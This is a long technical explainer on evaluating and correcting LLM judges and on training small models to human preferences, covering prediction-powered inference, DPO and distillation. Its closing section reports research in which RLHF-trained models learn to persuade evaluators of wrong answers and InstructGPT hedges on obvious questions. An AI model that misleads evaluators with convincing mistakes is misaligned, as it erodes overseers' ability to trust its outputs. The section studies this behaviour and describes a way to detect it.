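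A judge that reads both answers together should be tested on every pair in both orders and get credit only when it is right both times. If the better answer comes first in half the test pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores 50% by the usual measure but zero by this one. Reward models don't need this check because they score each answer separately.

A judge's accuracy should be compared with the accuracy of always picking the longer answer. Suppose that people preferred the longer answer in 70% of 500 test pairs. A judge that is right on 95% of those pairs and 28% of the others has an overall accuracy of 75%, only five points higher than always picking the longer answer. The team should report accuracy separately for pairs where people preferred the shorter answer, and for pairs whose lengths differ by less than about 10%. It can do the same for headings, lists and bold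 text.

Fluent but wrong answers are easy to make. An expert can copy 100 correct answers, change a name, number or conclusion in each copy, and have a language model polish the altered copies. The judge then chooses between each plain correct answer and its polished wrong version. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is at most about 10 points, which is small enough to detect the kind of failure Huang and colleagues found on LLMBar. This check matters even for a judge of taste, because a writing model trained against it may learn to produce polished mistakes.

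Finally, the team should break the results down by language, topic, type of text and, where possible, group of raters. In the Indian-language study, models' correlation with each other exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu, a difference that an overall average would hide. Even small groups need enough test pairs of their own. For a judge that is right 75% of the time, 25 pairs give a margin of error of 17 points. Halving that margin takes 100 pairs per group, so a team that cares about five languages needs about 500 pairs.

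## Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A small judge still makes mistakes after training, often in the same direction. If a team only needs an overall figure, such as the share of comparisons a new chatbot wins, it can correct that figure without fixing the judge. The team compares the judge's verdicts with people's on a random sample of items, then adjusts the figure by the average difference. This does not correct the individual verdicts.

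### Prediction-powered inference

The usual method for this is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in a 2023 paper of that name. For a win rate, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of n items and have people label them.
2. Run the judge on those items and on a much larger set of N items without human labels.
3. Average the judge's verdicts over the larger set.
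4. On the sample, subtract the judge's average from the human average. This estimates the correction the judge needs.
5. Add the correction to the average from step 3.

Suppose a judge model picks a chatbot as the winner on 58% of 5,000 items. On 300 separate items that people also labelled, the judge picks it on 60% and people pick it on 53%. The judge overstates the win rate by 7 points on those items, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 51%. The uncorrected estimate would be 58% with a margin of error of only 1.4 points, a range that excludes the better estimate.

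The corrected figure has its own uncertainty, which comes from both sets of items:

standard error = √(Var(J)/N + Var(H − J)/n)

J is the judge's verdict and H the human one, each counted as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The first term contributes little here because N is large. The second depends on how often the judge and people disagree. If they disagree on 25% of items, the variance of H − J is 0.25 − 0.07², or 0.245. The variance of the human labels alone is 0.249, so the correction doesn't help, and the standard error is 2.9 points with or without it. If they disagree on 10% of items, the correction lowers the standard error to 1.9 points.

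A refinement applies only part of the judge's information:

estimate = H_sample + λ(J_large − J_sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the plain correction, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is Cov(H, J) / ((1 + n/N) Var(J)), which is about 0.48 when the disagreement is 25%. The estimate is 53 + 0.48 × (58 − 60), about 52%. The table shows the standard errors for this example in percentage points.

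| Disagreement | Human labels alone | Plain correction | Weighted correction | Human labels needed to match the weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 770 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 390 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 2.8 | 310 |

With a poor judge, the plain correction is worse than ignoring the judge. The weighted version avoids this if the team knows the best λ, but the team has to estimate λ from the same few labels.

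Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on scientific data. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, they needed 189 human labels with the correction and 449 without it. The reduction was much smaller for a question about gene expression, from 900 labels to 764 with the correction. In every example, treating the predictions as true measurements gave a confidence interval that missed the right answer.

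### The limit on label savings

The number of human labels a judge can save depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. With unlimited judged items, each human label is worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used without the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can do better when the scores are yes or no and the labelled items are a random sample.

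They then prove a limit for judges that are no better than the system they judge. If the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the system succeeds, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so correction can save at most half of the human labels, however many items the judge scores.

Suppose, for example, that a system fails on 5% of its tasks and the judge is also wrong on 5% of items. At best, the judge flags every failure and an equal number of good answers, so half of its flags are false. In that case ρ² is 0.47, and 500 human labels combined with the judge's labels are worth about as much as 950 human labels alone. If the judge misses some of the failures, the 500 labels are worth less.

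This is a serious problem for small judges of strong systems. An 8-billion-parameter judge that often picks the wrong answer on JudgeBench can't save many labels when it checks a system that gets 95% of its mathematics right. High agreement doesn't solve the problem, since a judge that passes everything would agree with most of the labels but save none. The limit loosens only when the judge makes fewer mistakes than the system. If it makes half as many, for example, each label can be worth up to four labels instead of two. Dorner and colleagues point out that this is possible where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge.

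The theorem often doesn't apply to comparisons between two chatbots, because the system's score is then its win rate, which may be close to 50%, and most judges agree with people more often than that. In the example above, the judge with 10% disagreement saves more than half of the labels, but such a judge is hard to find for matters of taste. When wins and losses are equally common for both raters, ρ equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so doubling the value of the labels requires about 85% agreement. GPT-4 agreed with people about that often on MT-Bench, and Dorner and colleagues found that its judgments there sometimes came close to doubling the value of human labels but never did.

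On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the gain also stayed below a factor of two, except when the strongest models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little.

Even with these limits, skipping the correction can be much worse. Several systems may answer correctly every question that the judge does, plus some that it gets wrong. If the judge grades them against its own answers, each extra correct answer counts as a mistake, so the best system comes last. Dorner and colleagues produced this reversed ranking by using GPT-4's MMLU answers to grade Claude Sonnet and artificially improved versions of it.

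### Small samples and non-random labels

Many teams have only a few dozen labels for each system. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, developed a Python package called evalstats for this situation and tested its corrections in simulations. It gives no corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels per system, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. When people label n items out of a total of T, the labels are worth about:

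n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/T))

Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half labels. Below 0.2, the judge isn't worth using. For yes-or-no verdicts, these thresholds correspond to Cohen's kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. The two small judges in Tiwari's study fell far short, with ρ² values of 0.08 and 0.12.

A judge that agrees closely with humans can still need correction. When Arawjo simulated tests on uncorrected scores from 1 to 5, false positives peaked where common measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90. This is probably because a consistent judge's scores have little random noise to hide a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference between systems. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

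One of Arawjo's demonstrations uses artificial scores for two versions of a feedback tool. The new version writes more plainly and is truly 1.5 points better out of 25, but the judge rewards length, so the judge's raw scores put the new version 0.08 points behind. The judge still looks trustworthy by the usual standard, with an agreement of 0.83. With human labels for 15 of the 60 items under each version, the corrected difference is 1.43 points in the new version's favour, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

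The labelled items must be a random sample. Suppose the judge in the earlier example overstates the win rate by 12 points on hard requests and 2 points on easy ones, and the two are equally common. Its average bias is 7 points. But if 80% of the labelled items are hard, the team will measure a bias of 10 points and report a win rate of 48% instead of 51%. Reweighting can fix this if the team knows how likely each item was to enter the sample. Even without that information, Arawjo finds the correction worthwhile overall, particularly when the same items were labelled for both systems, but advises reporting the problem.

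Perfect agreement on a small sample is also misleading. If the judge matches people on all 30 labelled items, the method treats the judge as flawless, although it could easily be wrong on 5% of the rest. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items for each system, with one small error in each direction, and disclosing them.

### Estimation with known error rates

Another approach uses the judge's error rates directly. Suppose a judge catches 80% of a system's failures and wrongly flags 5% of its good answers. If it flags 14% of all answers, the failure rate is:

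(0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12%

Knowing the judge's exact error rates would make the 300 human labels in the example with 25% disagreement worth about 1,500. This doesn't contradict the limit on label savings, which applies only when the team doesn't know those rates. But a judge's error rates can change from one system to the next, and a small mistake in them can make the estimated failure rate very wrong. If the judge really flags 8% of good answers, the failure rate is 8.3%, not 12%.

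Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, use a range for each error rate instead of an exact figure. They calculate the ranges from the human-labelled sample, then find the failure rate and error rates within those ranges that best fit all the data. The ranges narrow as more labels are added.

In tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, limiting the error rates reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods that didn't. That is roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. Grouping the items by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately reduced the error by up to about 30%. The gains were largest with few labels.

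The method reduces random error but adds some bias. If a team sets the error rates to the wrong values, collecting more data won't remove that bias. When failures are rare, the false-positive rate matters most. In the example above, lowering the share of failures caught from 80% to 77% would move the estimate only from 12% to 12.5%, whereas the three-point change in the false-positive rate moved it by almost four points.

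### Choosing which items to label

A team may first want to know whether the judge is good enough to use. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of human labels needed to check this by choosing the items more carefully. It draws 20 random subsets of the dataset and measures how well the judge agrees with several other language models on each. It then selects the subset where this agreement is closest to that on the full dataset, and people label only those items.

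One method has people label a subset of items on which agreement between models is typical of the full dataset. Across 15 datasets, it reduced the average error in the judge's estimated reliability by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. It assumes that such a subset is also typical of agreement with people. The method estimates the judge's reliability, not a system's score, and the items it selects are not a simple random sample, so a team that also wants to correct a win rate should draw a random sample for that purpose.

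### The limits of removing length bias

Correcting a total doesn't help a team pick the best answers, because that choice depends on individual verdicts. A common remedy is to estimate how much the judge favours long answers and subtract that from each answer's score. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) show in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* that the judge's comparisons alone aren't enough to make this estimate.

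Suppose a judge picks a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, which is a gap of 1.0 in the Bradley-Terry model. The long answer may be better by 1.0, or the two may be equally good and the judge may be rewarding length. Comparing them with more answers doesn't settle this, because the quality of each new answer is also unknown. In tests, collecting 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about the size of the length bias.

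The software still produces a correction because it assumes that length and quality are unrelated. In a test designed to meet that assumption, the correction raised the share of the five best answers that Llama 3.1 8B found from 0.50 to 0.82. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and the same correction cut recovery of the best items from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where GPT-4 ranked the answers, recovery fell from 0.58 to 0.52. The SummEval result comes from only 20 articles, but simulations showed the same pattern. The correction stopped helping once the correlation between length and quality passed a point between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up.

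Human labels can show whether length matters. Xu and colleagues used them to fit a length and formatting correction for GPT-4o-mini on LLMBar. Agreement with people rose from 58% to 86% on one of the misleading sets and hardly changed on the ordinary set. With fewer labels, a team can check whether the correction lowers the judge's agreement with those labels, and leave it off if it does. With at least 10 trusted labels, this rule never applied a harmful correction in 6,000 trials. But even with 40 labels, it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

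A team can also have the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. Any consistent preference must then come from the length.

### Training or correcting with the same 500 labels

Training is the better use of 500 labels when the team needs good individual verdicts, for example to filter answers or train a writer, or when the judge will evaluate many systems. The judge's bias may differ between systems, so a correction has to be measured again for each one. Correcting ten systems with 300 labels each takes 3,000 labels. Correction is usually better for a single decision about one system, because its confidence interval is valid however bad the judge is, given a large enough random sample. Training doesn't provide that guarantee.

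A team can also split its human labels, using some to train the judge and the rest to correct it. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025) prove in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* that this beats a plain average of all the human labels only if the share of the variation in human scores that the trained judge explains is larger than the share of labels used for training. If 100 of 500 labels go to training, the judge must explain more than 20% of the variation.

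A trained judge has to meet a higher standard if a usable judge already exists. Suppose a prompted judge has a ρ² of 0.25. Correcting it with all 500 labels gives a variance proportional to 0.75/500. If 100 of those labels are used for training, only 400 are left for correction, and the trained judge needs a ρ² above 0.40 to give a lower variance. For evenly balanced verdicts, training would have to raise agreement from 75% to about 82%, which is a lot to expect from 100 labels on a broad task but plausible on a narrow one.

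Ye and colleagues tested how to divide labels between training and correction on wine reviews, training a small network on a frozen text model to predict critics' ratings. With 10,000 labels, using about 10% for training was best, and 5% to 20% worked nearly as well. For 500 labels, their fitted formula gives about 75 for training, although other tasks will have different curves. When labels were very scarce, prompting the model and then correcting its ratings worked better than training the network.

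They also trained the network to make its errors as uniform as possible instead of as small as possible, because the correction completely removes a constant error, such as scoring every wine exactly two points too low. This change reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%.

The labels used to correct a judge should be separate from the labels used to train it. A judge that has memorised its 500 training labels will agree with all of them, so the measured bias will be zero and the team will report the uncorrected total with a falsely narrow interval. Arawjo applies the same rule to prompts, because rewording a judge's instructions after reading its mistakes also fits the judge to those items. The correction labels can also serve as a test set, as long as nobody adjusts the judge afterwards.

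Every label can serve both purposes without breaking this rule. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, divide the labels into, say, ten parts and train ten models, each on nine parts. Each model's correction comes from the part it wasn't trained on, and the final estimate averages all ten. In their experiments, this consistently gave narrower intervals than a single split. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) proves that the estimate remains unbiased when the models are fine-tuned this way.

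With 500 labels, each judge would train on 450, and all 500 would contribute to the correction. The team would have to train ten judges and run each on all 5,000 items, for a total of 50,000 judgments, which is feasible with a small model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns against using all the labels to choose training settings or process the data before dividing them, because information from the held-out labels would then reach the model they are supposed to correct.

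## Training small writers to human preference

The preference pairs that train a judge can also train a writer, whose own answers people then judge.

### InstructGPT

The best-known case of human judgments making up for a model's small size is InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. People preferred the smallest version's answers to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. They still did when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples, although two researchers had spent only an hour each looking for a good prompt.

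The training followed the method that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries:

1. Contractors supplied good answers to about 13,000 requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. For another 33,000 requests, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings.
3. The writer answered 31,000 requests from OpenAI's customers, and reinforcement learning made answers with high reward scores more likely. A penalty kept the writer close to the model from step 1.

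The dataset was large. Ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36, so the rankings contained between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. But pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. Processing all the pairs from each request together solved the problem, and a small team that collects rankings should do the same.

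Training the small writer also required a larger model, because all three sizes learned from the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. The saving came after training, when the 1.3-billion-parameter writer could run without the reward model.

The raters for InstructGPT were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI chose them with a screening test that covered spotting sensitive text, agreeing with the researchers' rankings and answering delicate requests well. Of the 19 who replied to a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. The raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. A second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, so the models had not just learned the first group's tastes. But both groups came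 from the same suppliers, and almost all the data was in English.

The comparison between the two models reflects their ability to follow instructions more than their knowledge. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, and an instruction is often followed by more instructions. When the researchers asked the largest GPT-3 model in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story requests. When they asked what a list does in a piece of code, it produced four multiple-choice options. A much less knowledgeable model can give a better response than these by attempting the task.

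The requests also suited a model with this skill, since about 57% asked for new text or ideas and only about 18% were classification or question answering. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the larger InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

The study offers better evidence that the kind of data matters more than the amount. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Both versions did slightly worse on customers' requests than a version trained only on the 13,000 demonstrations.

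### LIMA and the claim that alignment is mostly style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used even less data. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a public collection. The requests were varied, but the answers all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

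Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 65% of comparisons with OpenAI's DaVinci003, which was trained on human feedback, and in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4. They also preferred LIMA's answers more often than those of another version of the same LLaMA model, trained on 52,000 machine-written examples.

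Zhou and colleagues explained the result with their superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which style to use with people. If so, a few examples should be enough to teach that style.

LIMA is too large to count as a small model, but the researchers also tested a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with GPT-3.5 grading its answers from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples didn't raise it further. The smaller model could learn from 1,000 examples, but training was more stable with at least 2,000.

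Even fewer examples can teach a format missing from the training data. The original 1,000 examples contained no conversations, and LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 conversations and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. The test covered only ten conversations, but the improvement is too large to be luck.

LIMA and InstructGPT also showed that loss on held-out text is a poor guide to when to stop training a writer. The loss began to rise, which normally means overfitting, while the answers were still improving. Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's final version by reading answers to 50 held-out requests. A small team can do this too, or have people compare a few saved versions.

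Later work supports part of the style claim. Lin and colleagues, who developed the URIAL prompt, found that fine-tuning mostly changed stylistic words. But *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), which reviews this research, argues that the ability to reason may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggest.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) tested the claim more directly. It compared a pretrained model fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples with the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The models trained on a single task performed far better on it. But when GPT-4o compared the answers to the mathematics problems, it chose the LIMA-trained model's more often, even though many of them were wrong.

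A small dataset can teach more than style if its examples demonstrate a skill, but a preference test can hide the difference between learning a skill and learning a style. GPT-4o followed the same instructions as the evaluators in the LIMA study, and a test that rewards a pleasant manner will make manner look like most of what training adds.

### Direct preference optimization

InstructGPT's way of learning from preference pairs required a separate reward model and a long cycle of generating and scoring answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced all of this with a single loss, known as DPO. They started from the goal of the reinforcement learning step, which is to maximise:

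average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

The constant β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let r(A) be the reward for answer A, π₀(A) the probability that the starting model writes it, and π(A) the probability that the trained writer does. The writer that best meets the goal is:

π(A) = π₀(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

With β at 0.1, if one answer earns 0.2 more reward than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by e², or about 7.4. Z, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible answer to the request, so nobody can calculate it in practice.

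Solving the equation for the reward gives:

r(A) = β ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) + β ln Z

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Z is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels out. The difference between the preferred answer A and the rejected answer B is:

m = β [ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))]

The predicted probability that people prefer A is 1/(1 + e^−m), and the training loss is ln(1 + e^−m). A developer can calculate both by running the writer and a frozen copy of the starting model on the two answers. Researchers also use the margin m, known as the implicit reward gap, to measure a pair's difficulty.

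Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer, A, 2 nats more likely and the rejected one 3 nats less likely. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so A is now about 7.4 times as likely as before and the rejected answer about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. The predicted probability that people prefer A is 62%, and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training.

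As with reward models, training adjusts the writer most on the pairs it gets wrong. The writer's output could degenerate in a simpler version of the method without this weighting.

A larger β keeps the writer closer to its starting point. With β at 0.5, the same changes in probability would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of 0.08, so changing the model further could reduce the loss very little.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it would be the same if the preferred answer had become 1 nat less likely and the rejected one 6 nats less likely. Training can therefore reduce the loss while making the preferred answer less likely. Developers should track the probability of preferred answers as well as the loss.

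Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters and found that it matched or beat reinforcement learning on summaries and single-turn dialogue. DPO is also much easier to run on one graphics card. It compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the starting model, but with LoRA that copy takes almost no extra memory, because switching off the added weights restores the starting model.

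The preference pairs stay fixed while the writer changes, and they may come from a different model. In that case, the researchers recommend fine-tuning the writer on the preferred answers before using DPO. DPO removes the separate judge, but the writer can still overoptimize because it learns from the same limited set of preferences.

### Distilling preferences from a larger model

Some researchers argue that DPO does little for the smallest models. Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*, reported that it raised Mistral 7B's MT-Bench score by 0.34 points out of ten, as graded by GPT-4. A 1.8-billion-parameter model gained only 0.07 points, and a 500-million-parameter model lost 0.02. The last two differences could easily be noise on an 80-question test, and the small models came from a different family than the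 large one.

Their remedy is to train a larger teacher model with DPO and use it to guide the small one. The student writes an answer, and at each point the researchers compare two versions of the teacher, one from before DPO and one from after. For each possible next word, they calculate the "advantage":

advantage = β ln(probability after DPO / probability before DPO)

The logarithm is 0.69 if DPO doubled the teacher's probability for a word and −0.69 if DPO halved it. Training moves the student towards words with a positive advantage, while a second term trains it to imitate good answers. The student gets guidance at every word, whereas ordinary DPO gives it one comparison per pair of answers. In a stronger version, the student first learns to match the DPO-trained teacher's word probabilities on both preferred and rejected answers.

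The table shows results for Llama 3.2 1B with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The preferences came from HelpSteer2, a modest dataset labelled by people. GPT-4 provided the scores for the first two measures, and the third is an average over standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | MT-Bench score | Win rate against the advantage-guided student | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before preference training | 3.29 | 36.8% | 42.0 |
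| Student after DPO | 3.38 | 39.3% | 42.5 |
| Advantage-guided student | 3.62 | 50.0% | 42.6 |
| Advantage-guided student, stronger version | 3.99 | 60.9% | 43.1 |
| Teacher after DPO | 6.38 | 90.3% | 63.8 |

The best student gained much more from the teacher than from DPO, but it closed less than a quarter of the gap to the teacher on MT-Bench and only about a twentieth on the standard tests. This fits the view that preference training mainly changes how a model answers. GPT-4 rated the answers higher, but no people judged them, so users may not agree.

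Another teacher-based method adds evidence against the idea that small models gain little from DPO. In *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a student model wrote four answers to each request, and a teacher model scored them. Each score combined the teacher's probability of writing that answer with its probability of picking it in a multiple-choice question. The student learned to match the probabilities these scores implied for each of the 24 possible rankings of the four answers. It could therefore learn that one answer was only slightly better than another, which a simple better-or-worse label would not show.

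With a 9-billion-parameter teacher, this raised the win rate of Gemma 2 2B on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 37.6% to 60.0%. DPO with the teacher's labels accounted for most of the gain, reaching 57.4%. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also improved by 13 points with DPO. Llama 3.1 70B judged the responses on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2, another set of requests. GPT-4 Turbo scored MT-Bench, where the gains were much smaller.

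The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Gu and colleagues used larger students that already followed instructions well, and about 60,000 training examples instead of several thousand. Their results make it unlikely that 2 or 3 billion parameters is too few for DPO, but they don't rule out a problem at 500 million.

The teacher mattered far more than the method. On AlpacaEval 2, the 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 33.6% after learning from Llama 3.1 8B with the new method, and 52.0% after learning from Gemma 2 9B with the same method. Plain DPO with Gemma's labels reached 49.4%. A team with limited time should therefore look for a better teacher before trying a more complicated loss.

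*Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, January 2026) uses the teacher less, having it write one answer to each request. The student then writes several of its own, scores them with the teacher's answer as a reference, and learns from its own ranking. For 1,000 requests with eight candidates each, this takes 1,000 calls to the teacher instead of the 8,000 needed for the teacher to score every candidate.

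The method uses no human preferences and is meant for organisations that can't send private data to an outside judge. Kou and colleagues report improvements on writing, mathematics and image captioning. They also prove that the training signal preserves the order of the student's scores, but not that the order is correct. Small models often judge badly when they are only prompted, so a team should check a sample of the student's rankings against human rankings before training on them.

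### Weak answers and weak labels

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a writer can learn from the difference between two answers even if both are worse than its own. Suppose a writer's answers score 6 out of 10 and it trains on a pair that score 5 and 3. Imitating the better answer would lower its score towards 5. DPO instead moves the writer in the direction that leads from 3 to 5, and continuing in that direction may take it beyond 6.

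The experiment used an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 that had been through ordinary fine-tuning but not preference training. The preferred answers came from Qwen2.5 3B, a much smaller model, and each was paired with a worse answer. After DPO on these pairs, the model averaged 0.4 points higher on benchmarks than the official Tülu 3 model, whose preference data came from much stronger models.

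Training on preferred answers from Llama 3.2 3B raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 5.5 points, although Llama was worse at the problems than Tülu. GSM8K measures whether answers are correct. Because the study compared benchmark scores, it doesn't establish that people would like the newly trained model as much as the official one.

The labels can also come from a weak model. Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used about 100,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset, in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful and harmless answer. They trained OPT-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, on half of the human labels, then used it to label the other half. They trained larger writers on its labels. For comparison, they trained the same writers on the crowd workers' labels for those pairs.

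A 1.3-billion-parameter writer scored an average of 4.84 when trained with the tiny model's labels, 4.63 with human labels, and 4.52 with labels from GPT-4, which had only a prompt. A reward model gave these scores. GPT-4 also compared the writers trained with the tiny model's labels and with human labels on 100 requests, and rated them about equally good. Neither evaluation used human judges.

The result is surprising because the tiny model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. The formula for noisy labels implies that if its mistakes were random, its 50,000 labels would be as useful as about 2,200 human ones. Tao and Li tested this by reversing human labels at random until the rate of agreement was the same. The writer's score fell to 3.91, so the tiny model's disagreements with people did much less harm than random errors.

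Most of those disagreements were on pairs of similar quality. The reward model's choice also matched the tiny model's in 44% of them, which suggests that many of the human labels were wrong. In one example, a user asked which vegetables have the most health benefits, and the crowd worker preferred an answer that only asked the user to clarify over one that listed kale and broccoli. Matching human feedback is easier when the feedback is this noisy, so a tiny model might do worse against careful expert labels.

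The main experiment used 50,000 human labels. In a test with a modest set of about 6,250, the tiny model's labels again did nearly as well as human ones (4.31 against 4.37). Both scores were lower than in the main experiment, even though this split should have left more pairs for training the writer. The comparison between the two kinds of label is still useful, but the effect of the number of labels is hard to interpret.

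### Pleasing evaluators and being right

The main objection to this work is that people can prefer wrong answers. A model trained on preferences learns to write whatever wins comparisons. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a confident mistake, training won't systematically favour the correct one.

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that open models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its style and followed instructions better, but improved little in factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble seeing the difference between these models and ChatGPT, even though targeted tests showed a clear gap. The paper concluded that open models needed better pretraining, and that more imitation couldn't replace it. A small writer's high win rate against a large model is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally capable.

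Those models only copied good-looking answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a worse effect when a writer was trained with a reward based on human approval. On questions about a text and on programming problems, the writer learned to persuade evaluators even when it was wrong, though nobody had asked it to mislead them. Convincing mistakes received a higher reward than obvious ones, so they became more common.

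Approval alone can't reveal this. Suppose that 60% of a writer's answers are correct both before and after training. Evaluators approve 90% of the correct answers both times, but their approval of wrong answers rises from 40% to 65%. Overall approval then rises from 70% to 80% although the writer is no more accurate, and the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 23% to about 33%.

The researchers also tried rewarding the writer only for correct answers, or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved and the training had fewer of these side effects, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the explanations were often unconvincing, so evaluators marked themselves as unsure. People need some way to see that an answer is right, and rewarding only correctness doesn't teach a writer to provide one.

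The instructions given to raters can also lead to unwanted behavior. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious. Asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility. They had also told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness during training, but they reversed that order for the final evaluation.

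Human feedback can make a model more accurate when raters can check the facts. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, such as summaries, InstructGPT models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters had the source text for these tasks, but not for the general-knowledge questions in TruthfulQA, where the smallest InstructGPT model got slightly worse.

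Preference training can also improve reasoning if the preferred answers are actually better. In the study by Gu and colleagues, DPO with the teacher's labels raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on GSM8K from 51.6% to 57.1%, and the weak pairs in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* had a similar effect on Tülu. These gains show that the method can improve more than persuasiveness. But in both cases a model supplied the answers or the labels, so hurried human raters might not have produced the same gains.

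The objection is therefore strongest for factual and technical questions that raters don't have time to check, and weakest for matters of taste, where the goal is to please the reader. A team whose writer handles both could reward correctness wherever a test or a known answer exists, and use human preferences for clarity and tone. This combination would address both the convincing mistakes and the correct answers that fail to convince, but no experiment described here tested it on a small writer.

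A team can also check whether its training has made mistakes more persuasive. It needs about 200 questions with known answers, and evaluators who see the writer's replies but not the answers. The evaluators mark which replies they would accept from the writer before and after training. If each version gets 80 questions wrong, a rise from 40% to 65% in the share of wrong replies accepted has a margin of error of about 15 points, so this test would detect it.
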